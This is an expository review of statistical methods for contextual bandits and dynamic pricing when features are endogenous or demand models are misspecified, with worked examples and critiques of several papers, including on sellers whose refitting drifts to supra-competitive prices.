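| IV-Greedy | 1 | −0.009 | 0.677 | 94.8% |
| IV-Greedy | 2 | −0.001 | 0.032 | 95.6% |
| 2SLS per arm | 1 | −0.575 | 0.095 | 0.3% |
| 2SLS per arm | 2 | −0.894 | 0.118 | 0.3% |
| OLS-UCB | 1 | 0.676 | 0.083 | 0% |
| OLS-UCB | 2 | 0.399 | 0.069 | 0% |
| Randomise-then-commit | 1 | −0.188 | 2.079 | 92.0% |
| Randomise-then-commit | 2 | −0.129 | 0.851 | 90.8% |

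IV-Greedy's intervals are reliable and its bias is close to zero. For the first arm, though, its estimates vary so much that its typical error is about 0.68, the same as OLS-UCB's. The first arm is the better choice for only a minority of users, so IV-Greedy has less data on it. For the second arm, IV-Greedy is far more accurate than the other algorithms. Its regret also levels off, while theirs keeps rising.

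### Whether exploration can remove the bias

Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary exploration can't correct self-fulfilling bias, because OLS remains biased even when the site chooses articles at random. Each article's regression is indeed biased when taken separately. But the site only needs to know which article is better for a given reader, and in this model the noise is the same whichever article it recommends. The noise therefore cancels when the site compares two articles, as does noise that depends only on the number of users in the delivery platform example.

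The numerical example makes this easy to check, although Li and colleagues don't make the comparison. Suppose the site recommends articles at random for a while. A regression on the risky article's readers gives

−1 + 17v

and one on the safe article's readers gives

0 + 2v

Both slopes are too high by 2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives −1 + 15v, the true difference between the articles, so the site needs no instrument. In the original example, the site goes wrong because it assumes the safe article's recorded reward doesn't vary with age, and so never runs the second regression. With this kind of noise, the safe article's records can be used to measure the bias, although Li and colleagues describe them as irrelevant to α.

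Even the greedy policy's data contain evidence of the error. An estimate of 2 implies that the two articles are equally good for readers at v = 0.5, where the site switches from one to the other, so recorded rewards should be about the same on both sides of the cutoff. Instead, they jump from about 4.9 for readers just below it to 11.4 for readers just above. The noise hardly changes between readers of almost the same age, so the jump of 6.5 is the true difference between the articles at that age. The site could therefore solve 0.5α − 1 = 6.5 to recover α = 15 without randomising anything, a method economists call regression discontinuity. The estimate of 2 is self-fulfilling only if the site looks at each article's data separately.

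The simulation doesn't test random exploration either. OLS-UCB explores by adding a bonus, but its choice still depends on the user's features, so its two regressions are fitted to different kinds of users and their biases don't cancel. The first arm is better when 2x + 2d exceeds 7, where d is the noisy feature and x is the other one. OLS-UCB's average estimates imply that it is better when 2.91x + 2.28d exceeds 7.35. At x = 0.8, OLS-UCB would switch to the first arm when d reaches about 2.2, instead of 2.7. If it had chosen arms by coin toss for long enough, the two regressions would have had the same bias and their difference would have given the right rule.

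Noise can also depend on the article. Free time might increase reading more for a long article than for a short one. Random recommendations then don't recover α, because the difference between the articles at a given age includes the average effect of free time at that age. But the site should include that effect when choosing what to recommend. If older readers finish long articles because they have more time, age is a good reason to recommend long articles to them, whatever effect age itself has. A site that used an instrument to find the effect of age alone would lose this useful information.

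Instruments are useful when the effect of the feature itself matters. That effect matters if the site plans to change the feature, or if the link between the feature and the noise may change, for example when the site expands to a country where people retire later. Instruments may also help when nobody can randomise the choice. Random comparisons are enough for deciding which article to show to the same kind of readers.

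### Action-centred estimators

Estimators that use this cancellation are called action-centred. Suppose the site recommends the risky article with a known probability p, which may depend on the reader's age. Write the average recorded reward at a given age as f for the safe article and f + τ for the risky one, where f includes any noise common to both. Now multiply each reward by D − p. The average is

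p(1 − p)(f + τ) − (1 − p)pf = p(1 − p)τ

and f has dropped out, whatever its shape. For readers at v = 0.5, with p = 0.1, the average of (D − p)R is 0.585. Dividing by 0.09 gives the true difference of 6.5. In practice, the site regresses the reward on (D − p) and (D − p)v, which gives the line −1 + 15v.

Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, apply the idea at LinkedIn, where a promotion can be a free trial or a credit of $50, $100 or $200 for people who post jobs. They add a spending limit to earlier bandit algorithms by Greenewald and colleagues and by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A limited budget makes it especially important to distinguish a high reward from a large effect. In one of their examples, a $100 credit raises the outcome by 3 percentage points among users who post a lot anyway, and by 15 points among persuadable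 users in the middle. Ranking users by how likely they are to post would give the credit to the first group, where it has less effect.

Their method first subtracts a forecast of what would happen without a promotion. Even large errors in the forecast don't bias the estimated effect, because they cancel along with f. A good forecast makes the estimates less variable. Lin and colleagues also derive the bias that results from fitting a separate regression for each promotion. This bias is the difference between two straight lines, each fitted to f among the users who received one of the actions. If both groups contain the same mix of users, the lines are the same and the bias is zero. This is why the slopes of 17 and 2 gave the right answer above.

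An action-centred estimator gains no information when the choice is certain, because D − p is always zero if p is 0 or 1. Information accumulates in proportion to p(1 − p), so a site that shows the less promising of two articles to a random 2% of readers needs about 13 times as many readers for the same precision as one that shows each half the time. The version of the algorithm that Lin and colleagues analyse randomises between two promotions only while the data leave more than one that could be best for the user. They prove that its total regret grows no faster than about Kd√T, with K promotions and d features. This bound grows faster than IV-Greedy's log T, but the method needs no instrument.

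They tested a related version on real LinkedIn user features with simulated outcomes. Over 6,000 rounds its regret was 498, compared with 620 for the best competing method, which used the same forecast but fitted a separate regression for each promotion. Most of this improvement seems to come from starting with estimates of each promotion's effect from 10,000 earlier records, rather than from centring. Those estimates lowered the regret by 94, so without them it would have been only about 28 below the competitor's. The simulated outcomes also contain no noise that depends on both the user and the promotion, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle such noise.

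### When the features belong to the options

The noisy feature in these examples describes the user, but in other bandits the features describe the options. *Causal Bandits* (Zhang, Chen and Singh, 2022) gives the example of a platform that recommends products whose sellers set the prices. Sellers charge more for products they expect to be popular, so price is correlated with a product's hidden appeal. Recommending products at random doesn't remove this correlation, because the expensive products are still the more popular ones.

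A platform that takes prices as given may not want to remove the bias. To pick the product that will sell best, it needs to predict sales at the current price, and a high price is a useful sign of popularity. In *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, Della Vecchia and Basu (2023) prove that when regressors are endogenous, forecasts based on the true coefficients have larger squared errors than forecasts from the best least-squares fit, and the total difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The true coefficient becomes useful when someone plans to change the price.

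Their own method, O2SLS, estimates it by updating both stages of 2SLS after each observation. They measure its performance in two ways. The first adds up the squared differences between predictions from the estimated coefficients and predictions from the true ones. With d_x regressors and d_z instruments, this total grows no faster than d_x d_z (log T)², so the average per round soon becomes negligible. The second compares how well the two sets of coefficients predict the actual outcomes. Its bound has an extra term that grows roughly like γ√(d_z T), where γ measures how strongly the noise in the two stages is related. Della Vecchia and Basu wrongly identify this term with self-fulfilling bias, which comes from the learner's choice of data. The learner makes no choices in this part of their paper.

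For bandits, OFUL-IV combines O2SLS with OFUL, an algorithm that picks the option with the highest reward consistent with its current confidence region. OFUL-IV has regret of at most about √(d_x d_z T) log T, close to what OFUL achieves without endogeneity. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, it had lower regret than OFUL, and its advantage grew as the endogeneity became stronger.

In one of these simulations, a restaurant chooses a price each day to maximise sales. Raising the price by 1 lowers sales by 1. A festival on one day in ten raises both prices and sales. The cost of materials affects the price but not sales directly, so it serves as the instrument. When the festival's effect on sales was large, OFUL estimated that higher prices increase sales, and its regret was much higher than that of OFUL-IV.

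OFUL-IV's estimates also got worse as the festival's effect grew, which valid instruments should prevent. A likely cause is that the sales equation has no constant. If a festival adds 6 to sales on one day in ten, the noise averages 0.6 instead of zero. Without a constant, both OLS and 2SLS attribute part of that average to price.

The restaurant could also manage without the instrument by choosing at random between a higher and a lower price each day and comparing sales in the two groups of days. The festival's effect would cancel because it raises every price available that day by the same amount and affects sales equally whichever price the restaurant picks. The other bandit simulations in the paper also give all options the same noise within a round. They show that OFUL-IV beats an algorithm that ignores endogeneity, but not that a bandit of this kind needs an instrument.

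### BanditIV and advertising auctions

Zhang and colleagues give each option its own noise. Their algorithm, BanditIV, receives the instruments for every option, chooses an option, and only then receives that option's features. A variant, ε-BanditIV, also picks a random option with a probability that falls roughly like 1/√t in round t. Its regret grows no faster than about k√T, where k is the number of instruments and T is the number of rounds. The random choices make its estimates consistent and normal in the limit. In 1,000 simulated runs, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient about 94.5% of the time.

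In simulations with 50 options and 2,000 rounds, both versions had less biased estimates and lower regret than OFUL and Thompson sampling. A valid instrument should reduce bias, but the lower regret is harder to interpret. Each option has a single feature, and the noise biases the estimate of its coefficient upwards. If the true coefficient is positive, as in the test of the confidence intervals, an estimate that is too high still ranks the options in the same order. The gap in regret may come from how Zhang and colleagues measure it. They leave out the noise and compare options by the part of their features that the instruments predict, which is also what BanditIV uses to choose.

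An algorithm that bases its choices on the instruments can also use a simpler method, regressing the reward directly on them. Ordinary least squares is then consistent because the instruments are uncorrelated with the noise. Della Vecchia and Basu tried this in their own setting, and its regret was higher than OFUL-IV's and rose with the size of the true coefficients. Larger coefficients increase the noise that the unpredictable part of the features adds to the reward.

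Zhang and colleagues also applied BanditIV to real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete in an instant auction each time someone opens a web page. The advertiser wants to know how much revenue it gains from showing its advertisement. Rivals may bid more when demand is high, and the advertiser would then tend to lose auctions when its revenue would have been high anyway. If it compared the auctions it won with those it lost, it would therefore underestimate the effect of advertising.

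The test ran for 2,000 rounds on auction records from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company. After the last round, the estimation errors of OFUL and Thompson sampling were about 2.7 to more than 3 times those of the two BanditIV versions. However, Zhang and colleagues simulated the instrument. They suggest that a real advertiser could use the amount of political advertising as the instrument, because it crowds out commercial advertisements. This might fail near an election if people following the news also shop less.

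Unlike the news site, the advertiser needs the effect of the feature itself, because its bid changes whether people see the advertisement. It can also create its own instrument through exploration, as a retailer does by adding small random changes to its prices. Zhang and colleagues point out that an advertiser can randomise its own bid but not who sees its advertisement, since that also depends on rivals' bids. Suppose a high bid wins 60% of auctions and a low bid wins 20%, and average revenue before paying for the advertisement is 0.08 higher with the high bid. The effect of showing the advertisement is then 0.08/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. This is the effect in auctions that only the high bid wins, but the paper's model assumes that the effect is the same everywhere.

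## Retail pricing with the wrong demand model

A retailer can add small random changes to its prices and use them as an instrument, as the advertiser in the last section did with its bids. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) develops this method for a seller that fits the wrong demand curve. Unlike the restaurant in the OFUL-IV example, whose sales equation omitted a festival, this seller records every feature that matters, but its estimate of how price affects sales can still have the wrong sign.

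### How a wrong curve makes price endogenous

In Nambiar and colleagues' model, sales are

bp + f(x) + ε

where p is the price, b is a negative number, x stands for product features such as brand or weeks since launch, and ε is ordinary noise. The function f may be curved, but the seller assumes it is a straight line and fits

a + bp + cx

The noise in the fitted equation is therefore f(x) − (a + cx) + ε. The misfit, f(x) − (a + cx), depends on the features. The seller also uses the features to set the price, so the price and the misfit can be correlated.

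For example, suppose a dress has average sales of 20 − p in its launch week and 8 − p in each of the next two weeks, so b = −1. With x as the number of weeks since launch, the line that best fits f is 18 − 6x. Under this model, a price of 9 − 3x maximises revenue, but the chain doesn't allow prices below 4.

| Weeks since launch | f(x) | Fitted line | Misfit | Price | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
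| 0 | 20 | 18 | +2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 4 (3 without the floor) | 4 |

If the seller now regresses average sales on price and weeks, it gets

−88 + 11p + 24x

This fits all three weeks exactly, but the price coefficient is +11 instead of −1. In the last week, the floor pushes the price above the seller's usual pattern, and demand also happens to be above the fitted line.

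The bias in this example depends on the floor. A shared cause isn't enough to make price endogenous, though Nambiar and colleagues argue that price is endogenous because it depends on the same features as the misfit. They prove in the same paper that the misfit around the best-fitting line is uncorrelated with any price that is an exact linear function of the features. Without the floor, the products of price and misfit in the table would sum to 18 − 24 + 6 = 0. The seller still couldn't estimate b, because the price would always be 9 − 3x and the regression couldn't separate the effect of price from that of weeks. The floor moves the price off that line, but only in a week with a positive misfit. Price ladders, which are fixed lists of allowed prices such as $9.99 and $19.99, also make price a nonlinear function of the features.

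Giving each week its own constant would remove the misfit. But the seller charges the same price each time a given week recurs, so the data couldn't separate the effect of the price from that of the week. The seller needs price changes that don't depend on the features.

### Random price shocks

Nambiar and colleagues' random price shock algorithm makes such changes. Each period it calculates the price that looks best under its current estimates, then raises or lowers it by a small amount with equal probability. The final price is still endogenous because it includes the calculated price, but this random shock is unrelated to the features and the noise, so it can serve as an instrument. The algorithm estimates b by regressing sales on the shock, then subtracts the estimated effect of price from sales and regresses the remainder on the features.

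Suppose the seller of the dress applies the floor and then adds a random shock of +1 or −1 to the price. In any given week, the price is 2 higher after an upward shock than after a downward one, and average sales are 2 lower, so using the shocks as an instrument gives an estimate of −1 for b. An ordinary regression of sales on price and weeks gives −0.37 on the same data. With shocks of 0.5, the regression gives +1.18, and its estimate approaches +11 as the shocks shrink. Random price changes therefore don't remove the bias unless the seller uses them as an instrument.

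In period t the size of the shock is (δ/2)t^(−1/4), where δ is a lower bound on the width of the allowed price range. By period 16 the shocks are half their original size, and by period 10,000 they are a tenth.

This rate balances two revenue losses. A shock of size Δ loses |b|Δ² in revenue on average, and over T periods these losses add up to order √T. Errors in the estimate of b also reduce revenue, in proportion to their square. The squared error shrinks like the reciprocal of the sum of squared shocks so far, or about 1/√t, so this loss also grows like √T. If the shocks shrank faster, like t^(−0.4), the first loss would grow only like T^0.2, but the second like T^0.8.

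Nambiar and colleagues prove that total regret grows no faster than about (m + 1)√T, where m is the number of features, and that no pricing rule can improve on √T. When prices are restricted to a fixed ladder, the algorithm occasionally moves one step up or down instead, and the bound rises to T^(2/3).

These bounds compare the seller with one who knows the best linear model. Compared with one who knows the true curve, the seller loses the average squared misfit divided by 4|b| every period. For the dress, ignoring the floor, this loss is 2 per week out of a possible 44, or about 4.5%.

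### How the bias depends on the misfit

Nambiar and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Average sales were

1/(2(x + γ)) + 1 − 0.9p

so the true price coefficient is −0.9. The parameter γ determines how sharply demand curves with the feature. At γ = 1.02, f falls from 26 to about 1.25 as x rises from −1 to 1, and most of the fall comes near x = −1. At γ = 2, it falls only from 1.5 to 1.17 and is close to a straight line.

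The table shows the average estimate of b after 5,000 periods. One-step regression also adds random shocks to its prices, but doesn't use them as an instrument.

| γ | Random price shocks | One-step regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | −0.94 | −0.50 |
| 1.03 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1.05 | −0.91 | −0.50 |
| 1.10 | −0.92 | −0.53 |
| 1.25 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| 1.5 (misprinted as 1.05) | −0.91 | −0.77 |
| 2.00 | −0.90 | −0.86 |

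The algorithms assume that b is between −1.2 and −0.5, so an estimate of −0.50 is at the edge of the allowed range and understates the bias. At γ = 1.03, for instance, the best linear prices would hit the $0.69 price floor in about 27% of periods. A regression on those prices, with no shocks and no restriction on b, would estimate b at about +3.9, according to the limit formula for OLS.

At γ = 2, one-step regression had a small bias but earned more revenue than the shock method because its estimates were less variable. The instrument is therefore worth using only when the model fits badly. Even then, it corrects the price coefficient but not the shape of the demand curve. At γ = 1.03, the best linear prices earn about a quarter less revenue than a seller who knew the true curve could earn.

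### A simulated fashion retailer

Nambiar and colleagues also worked with Oracle Retail, a software company, on three years of sales data from a chain of department stores. For four types of product, OLS gave price coefficients close to zero, and one was positive. They re-estimated the coefficients by 2SLS, using the average price that week in the chain's other districts as the instrument. They modeled the effect of the features with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

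They treated the result as true demand and had three algorithms set prices under it for 35 weeks, always within 20% of what the chain had charged. The greedy algorithm uses ordinary regression and adds no shocks.

| Product type | True b | Random price shocks | Greedy | One-step regression | Revenue gain of shocks over one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.278 | −0.279 | −0.085 | −0.119 | 3.3% |
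| 2 | −0.280 | −0.276 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 7.0% |
| 3 | −0.383 | −0.377 | −0.128 | −0.122 | 20.3% |
| 4 | −0.383 | −0.375 | −0.149 | −0.131 | 15.3% |

The shock method earned between 0.9% and 3.5% less than a seller who knew the demand function. Its smallest gain over one-step regression, 3.3%, is well below the 8–20% that the abstract gives for competing algorithms.

The experiment shows that the method can recover a coefficient built into a simulation. It is weaker evidence about the chain's real customers, because the "true" coefficients depend on the instrument. In Bray and colleagues' grocery data, estimates from the same kind of instrument didn't convincingly match the experimental ones. The simulation may also have a source of bias besides the misfit, because Nambiar and colleagues suspect that keeping prices close to the historical ones ties them to whatever the chain's managers knew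 about demand.

### When a wrong line leads to the right price

Besbes and Zeevi (2012) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, showing that a seller who fits a straight line to a curved demand function can still end up charging the best price. Their seller has one product and no competitors, and demand depends only on price. The seller charges its current price for a while, then a slightly different one, and draws a line through the two average sales figures. It then moves to the price that maximises revenue under that line, discards the old data and starts again.

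Close to the current price p, the line has almost the same height and slope as the true demand curve λ(p). The next price is therefore about

p/2 − λ(p)/(2λ′(p))

At a fixed point the next price equals p, so λ(p) + pλ′(p) = 0. This is also the condition for maximising true revenue, so the only fixed point is the best price, even though the line may be badly wrong at other prices. For example, if demand is exp(−0.5p), the next price is p/2 + 1. A seller who starts at 4.5 moves to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and so on towards the best price, 2.

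As with the refitting maps in earlier sections, convergence depends on the map's slope, which here is λλ″/(2λ′²). Besbes and Zeevi require the slope to be below 1 in absolute value at every allowed price; for exponential demand, it is always 0.5. They prove that, with suitably chosen test prices, regret grows no faster than about (log T)²√T. In simulations of 1,000 periods with two kinds of curved demand, a version of the method that kept all its data earned 80% to 97% of the best possible revenue, depending on the settings. When demand was linear, it earned 87% to 95%.

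Besbes and Zeevi's proofs assume that the seller discards old data, to keep the mathematics tractable. Keeping old data worked well in those simulations and damped harmful swings in earlier examples, but it can make the result depend on the starting price. In another of their simulations, demand was exp(−0.5p), the best price was 2, and sellers started at 4.5. Sellers who used only recent data ended up close to the best price. Those who pooled all their data had prices clustered around 2.75 after 10,000 periods, because early sales at high prices still affected the fitted line.

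The seller also has to estimate both the intercept and the slope. With exponential demand, sales at a price of zero would be 1. A seller who fixes the intercept at this correct value and estimates only the slope settles at a price of about 1.39, where sales are half the intercept. With some other demand curves, the price would oscillate forever, and Besbes and Zeevi point out that the seller might conclude the market was changing.

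The seller in Nambiar and colleagues' model has a harder problem because its demand curve shifts with the features. Besbes and Zeevi's seller compares two nearby prices on the same curve, so the error from curvature shrinks as the prices get closer. When the dress seller compares sales at 9 and at 4, it is also comparing a launch week with an ordinary week, and that difference remains however close the prices are. The coin toss solves this problem because periods with upward and downward price shocks have the same mix of features on average.

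Both methods therefore measure the slope from small, deliberate price changes, but their results differ. Besbes and Zeevi's seller needs only one price, and a line can lead to it exactly. The best prices for the dress are 10, 4 and 4, which no straight line can match.

### Platforms that set a fee instead of a price

Ticketmaster and DoorDash set a service fee, but the price customers pay also depends on supply and demand. In *From Confounding to Learning*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2026) study how such a platform can learn the demand curve from the prices and quantities it records.

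Suppose sellers ask s + Q for the last of Q units, buyers are willing to pay d − Q for it, and the platform charges a fee a. The market clears when s + Q + a = d − Q, so the quantity and the buyer's price are

Q = (d − s − a)/2 and P = (d + s + a)/2

The slope of the demand curve is −1. But if s and a are constant and only d varies, price and quantity rise together, and a regression of price on quantity gives +1. Every observation then lies on the supply curve. If s + a varies independently of d, the regression gives

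(Var(d) − Var(s + a)) / (Var(d) + Var(s + a))

so the slope has the wrong sign whenever demand varies more than supply and fees combined.

Ai and colleagues use the fee as the instrument. Raising the fee by 2 lowers the quantity by 1 and raises the buyer's price by 1, and dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives the true slope of −1. The fee can depend on past sales and recorded features, as long as the estimator uses only the part of the fee that the features don't predict. But the platform must set the fee without any other information about the current demand shock.

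The platform sees supply before choosing the fee. In the example, the best fee is half the difference between expected d and s, so it changes whenever supply does, and the platform doesn't have to randomize it. Ai and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable regret grows like the smaller of √T and 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the supply shocks. If supply hardly varies, however, the platform has to add random noise to the fee, which shrinks like t^(−1/4), the same rate as Nambiar and colleagues' price shocks.

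One study estimated demand from hourly data from Talabat, a food-delivery company, in 21 Egyptian cities. An ordinary regression of price on the number of orders gave a slope of −0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. Taken literally, this would mean that a tiny price rise drives away almost all customers. With the fee as an instrument, the slope was −7.18, so a 1% price rise would lower orders by about 0.53%.

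This second estimate is more plausible, but the instrument is questionable because the recorded fee includes coupons and couriers' pay. If Talabat offers more coupons in slow hours, or pays couriers more when orders surge, the fee is correlated with demand. Ai and colleagues mention a similar risk from extra delivery capacity at dinner time.

They also estimate that Talabat could raise its hourly fee revenue from 111 to 611 Egyptian pounds by charging more in busy hours and less in quiet ones, with the average fee unchanged at 4.90. They call this figure optimistic, and it seems unrealistic. Dividing 611 by 4.90 gives 125 orders per hour, while the average hour in the estimation data had about 30. Unless some fees were negative, Talabat would have to collect most of its fees in hours with several times the usual number of orders, even though higher fees would reduce orders then.

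### A seller that never settles on a price

A seller with a wrong model can also keep changing its price forever because of how it explores. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study a seller that uses Thompson sampling to choose among a few demand models, none of them correct. Each period the seller draws one model at random from its current beliefs and charges the best price under that model.

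Suppose average sales at price p are truly 15 − 2p. The seller wrongly believes that raising the price by 1 reduces average sales by only 1, and it considers two models, 12 − p and 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second.

| Price | True average sales | Prediction of 12 − p | Prediction of 8 − p | Model closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 − p |
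| 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 12 − p |

Charging either 4 or 6 produces evidence for the model that recommends the other price. Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases the seller's beliefs never settle. Here the evidence is equally strong at both prices, so in the long run the seller charges each price half the time. Its average revenue is 23, compared with 28.1 at the best price of 3.75.

A seller cycles between models only if it underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and the true intercept lies in an intermediate range, here 14 to 16. A seller that overestimates price sensitivity eventually settles on one model, but chance in the early sales may determine which, as with the news site's estimates. Dai and colleagues credit Nyarko with first showing, in 1991, that a monopolist with a wrong demand model can cycle forever.

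The cycling in this example also depends on the seller considering only two intercepts. If the seller could estimate any intercept but kept the wrong slope, and always charged the price that looked best, each refit would halve the price's distance from 5 and move it to the other side of 5. The price would settle at 5 and earn 25. If the seller also estimated the slope, by testing two prices as Besbes and Zeevi's seller does, it would find the best price, 3.75.

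## Competing sellers who leave rivals' prices out of the regression

The sellers in the last section had no competitors. If a shop has a rival, its sales also depend on the rival's price. A regression of the shop's sales on its own price alone leaves the effect of the rival's price in the noise. When the two prices tend to move together, the shop's own price is endogenous, even if demand is linear.

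Some researchers in revenue management conjectured that single-seller models might still capture the effects of competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) showed in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* that whether they do depends on the starting data. Two sellers who keep refitting such models can end up at the competitive price, the price they would choose if they colluded, or some other price. Two papers from 2026 examine which of these outcomes to expect.

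### Two sellers and one omitted price

The numbers in this example are an addition to those papers, but Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, derive the same formula for the final price. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each has average sales of

a − b × (own price) + g × (rival's price)

where b is greater than g. Each seller regresses its sales on its own price. If the two prices vary equally and have correlation ρ, the omitted term adds gρ to the slope, by the OLS limit formula. The seller therefore estimates its customers' price sensitivity as b − gρ instead of b.

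A seller maximises revenue under a fitted line where sales equal the estimated sensitivity times the price. If both sellers charge p, each has average sales of a − (b − g)p. Prices therefore come to rest where

a − (b − g)p = (b − gρ)p

which gives

p = a / (2b − g(1 + ρ))

The table uses a = 10, b = 2 and g = 1.

| Correlation ρ | Estimated sensitivity | Resting price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
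| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

At ρ = 0 the sellers settle at the competitive (Nash equilibrium) price, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. At ρ = 1 they settle at the joint-monopoly price, which maximises their combined revenue. Baek and colleagues show that ρ works like a degree of collusion, because the sellers settle at the price they would choose if each maximised its own revenue plus ρ times its rival's.

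When both sellers charge 5, either could raise its revenue from 25 to 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75, if the rival stayed at 5. But neither seller can see this in its records, because whenever one charged less, the other did too, and the lower price brought in few extra customers. In most of the earlier cases, the bias cost the learner money. Here a positive correlation raises both sellers' revenue at their customers' expense.

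### Correlation that refitting creates

In Baek and colleagues' model, each of N identical firms first sets random prices for a while, independently of the others. In every later period, each firm fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises predicted revenue, and adds the result to its records. It keeps all its old data and never experiments again.

The refitting itself then creates the correlation. Suppose the two sellers in the example each start with 100 random prices with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The next table, also an addition, follows the sellers and leaves out ordinary noise in sales.

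| Refit | Correlation in the records | Estimated sensitivity | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 4.53 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 4.69 |

The first estimate is correct, and both sellers raise their prices in response. Each seller's records now contain one unusually high price, charged when the rival's price was also unusually high. The next regression therefore underestimates price sensitivity, so both sellers raise their prices again. The correlation between their prices grows, and the prices approach 5.

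Baek and colleagues prove that this common movement doesn't reverse. If a seller's price falls back to its own historical average while its rival's is still above average, the new observation doesn't change the seller's estimated slope. But the rival's rising prices increase the seller's sales, which raises its fitted intercept and pushes its price back up.

The main theorem applies when every firm's average starting price is above its best response to its rivals' average starting price, or when every firm's is below. In the example, the best response is (10 + rival's price)/4. Starting averages of 4 and 4.5 qualify because the best responses, 3.63 and 3.5, are both lower. Averages of 2.5 and 4.5 don't qualify, because one seller would raise its price and the other would cut it. When the condition holds, all prices end up above the competitive level, though firms that start too low take some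 time to get there. The proof assumes linear demand, identical firms, a limited price range, and long periods of both random pricing and refitting.

Baek and colleagues also calculate where prices end up when all firms start from the same average price, in the limit of very little random variation and endless refitting. If the starting average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices return to it. For instance, sellers who start at 4 first cut their prices to 3.5. Because they cut together, each concludes that customers care little about price, and both raise their prices again. If the starting average is below the competitive price, prices rise to the monopoly level or to the highest price allowed. Sellers who start at 3.4 stay near 3.4, while sellers who start at 3.3 end up near 5.

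This boundary is less sharp with finite data. Baek and colleagues' simulations use the demand curve from the example in different units, with a competitive price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1. Each run lasted 10,000 periods and began with 100 random prices averaging 0.66. Prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of the runs and ended close to the monopoly level in most of the others.

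The starting condition is fairly easy to meet if firms begin with similar prices. When Baek and colleagues drew the starting averages of ten firms from a common range, the final price averaged 0.758, about 14% above the competitive level. Across different ranges it varied from 0.652 to 1. More variable random pricing brings prices closer to the competitive level, because it gives each seller more price changes that its rivals don't share. In the two-seller example, increasing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 would reduce the correlation after the first joint increase from 0.28 to 0.004.

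### Simulated rents in Boston

Baek and colleagues simulated Boston's rental market to see whether the result depends on linear demand and identical firms. They treated 801 representative rentals as separate firms and used a logit demand model, in which each household chooses among all the rentals according to rent and features. Each landlord's regression used only its own rent and market share.

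After 50 periods of random rents and 450 of refitting, the median rent was above the competitive level for most starting points, which ranged from 80% to 130% of that level. Rents ended closest to the competitive level when landlords started there, and ended higher when they started well above or below it. In separate runs, rents were already too high after five rounds of refitting. The monopoly benchmark was about 25% above the competitive level.

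These simulations show what could happen if landlords adopted this kind of pricing. They can't show that Boston's actual rents are too high, because Baek and colleagues chose the landlords' costs so that observed rents would be competitive. The timing depends on how long a period lasts. If landlords changed rents monthly, the 50 periods of random pricing alone would take more than four years.

### Correlation between the sellers' experiments

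Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers who never stop experimenting. Each seller keeps a base price for a batch of periods and makes small changes around it. It then fits a line to that batch's data alone, moves its base price part or all of the way to the price that looks best under that fit, and starts another batch. Over time, the batches get longer and the experimental changes get smaller. A seller may see some, all or none of its rivals' prices, and its regression includes the ones it sees.

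If sellers see only their own prices, the long-run price depends on how their experiments are correlated. A seller acts as if a rival would change its price by

Cov(own experiment, rival's experiment) / Var(own experiment)

for each unit of its own price change. Economists call such a belief a conjectural variation, and they usually assume it as part of a firm's psychology. In Light and Wang's model, sellers hold no beliefs about their rivals, and the number comes from omitted-variable bias. For two sellers who experiment equally, it equals ρ, and the final price is the one in the first table. For example, suppose each seller alternates between a high and a low price. If the second charges its high price in 75% of the periods when the first does, and in 25% of the others, the number is 0.5 and both prices settle at 4.

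Sellers' price experiments can be correlated even if the sellers don't coordinate. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can update prices, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at the same times. Many sellers also use the same repricing services, some of which reset prices at night.

Independent experiments lead to the competitive price in this model, whereas independent random pricing led to higher prices in Baek and colleagues' model, because the sellers run their regressions on different data. Light and Wang's sellers compare prices only within a batch, when their base prices are constant, so a joint rise in prices from one batch to the next doesn't affect the estimated slope. Baek and colleagues' sellers use their whole history, in which the joint rise soon outweighs the original random variation.

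### When prices settle

Light and Wang's proof of convergence requires that the price a seller aims for not be too sensitive to current prices. For linear demand and non-negative correlations, two sellers who see only their own prices satisfy the condition if

g(1 + 3ρ) < 2b

With b = 2 and g = 1, this holds for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 1, sellers who start at prices of 4 and 6 and move all the way to their new targets would swap prices forever. If they moved halfway, both would reach 5 in one step, so the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

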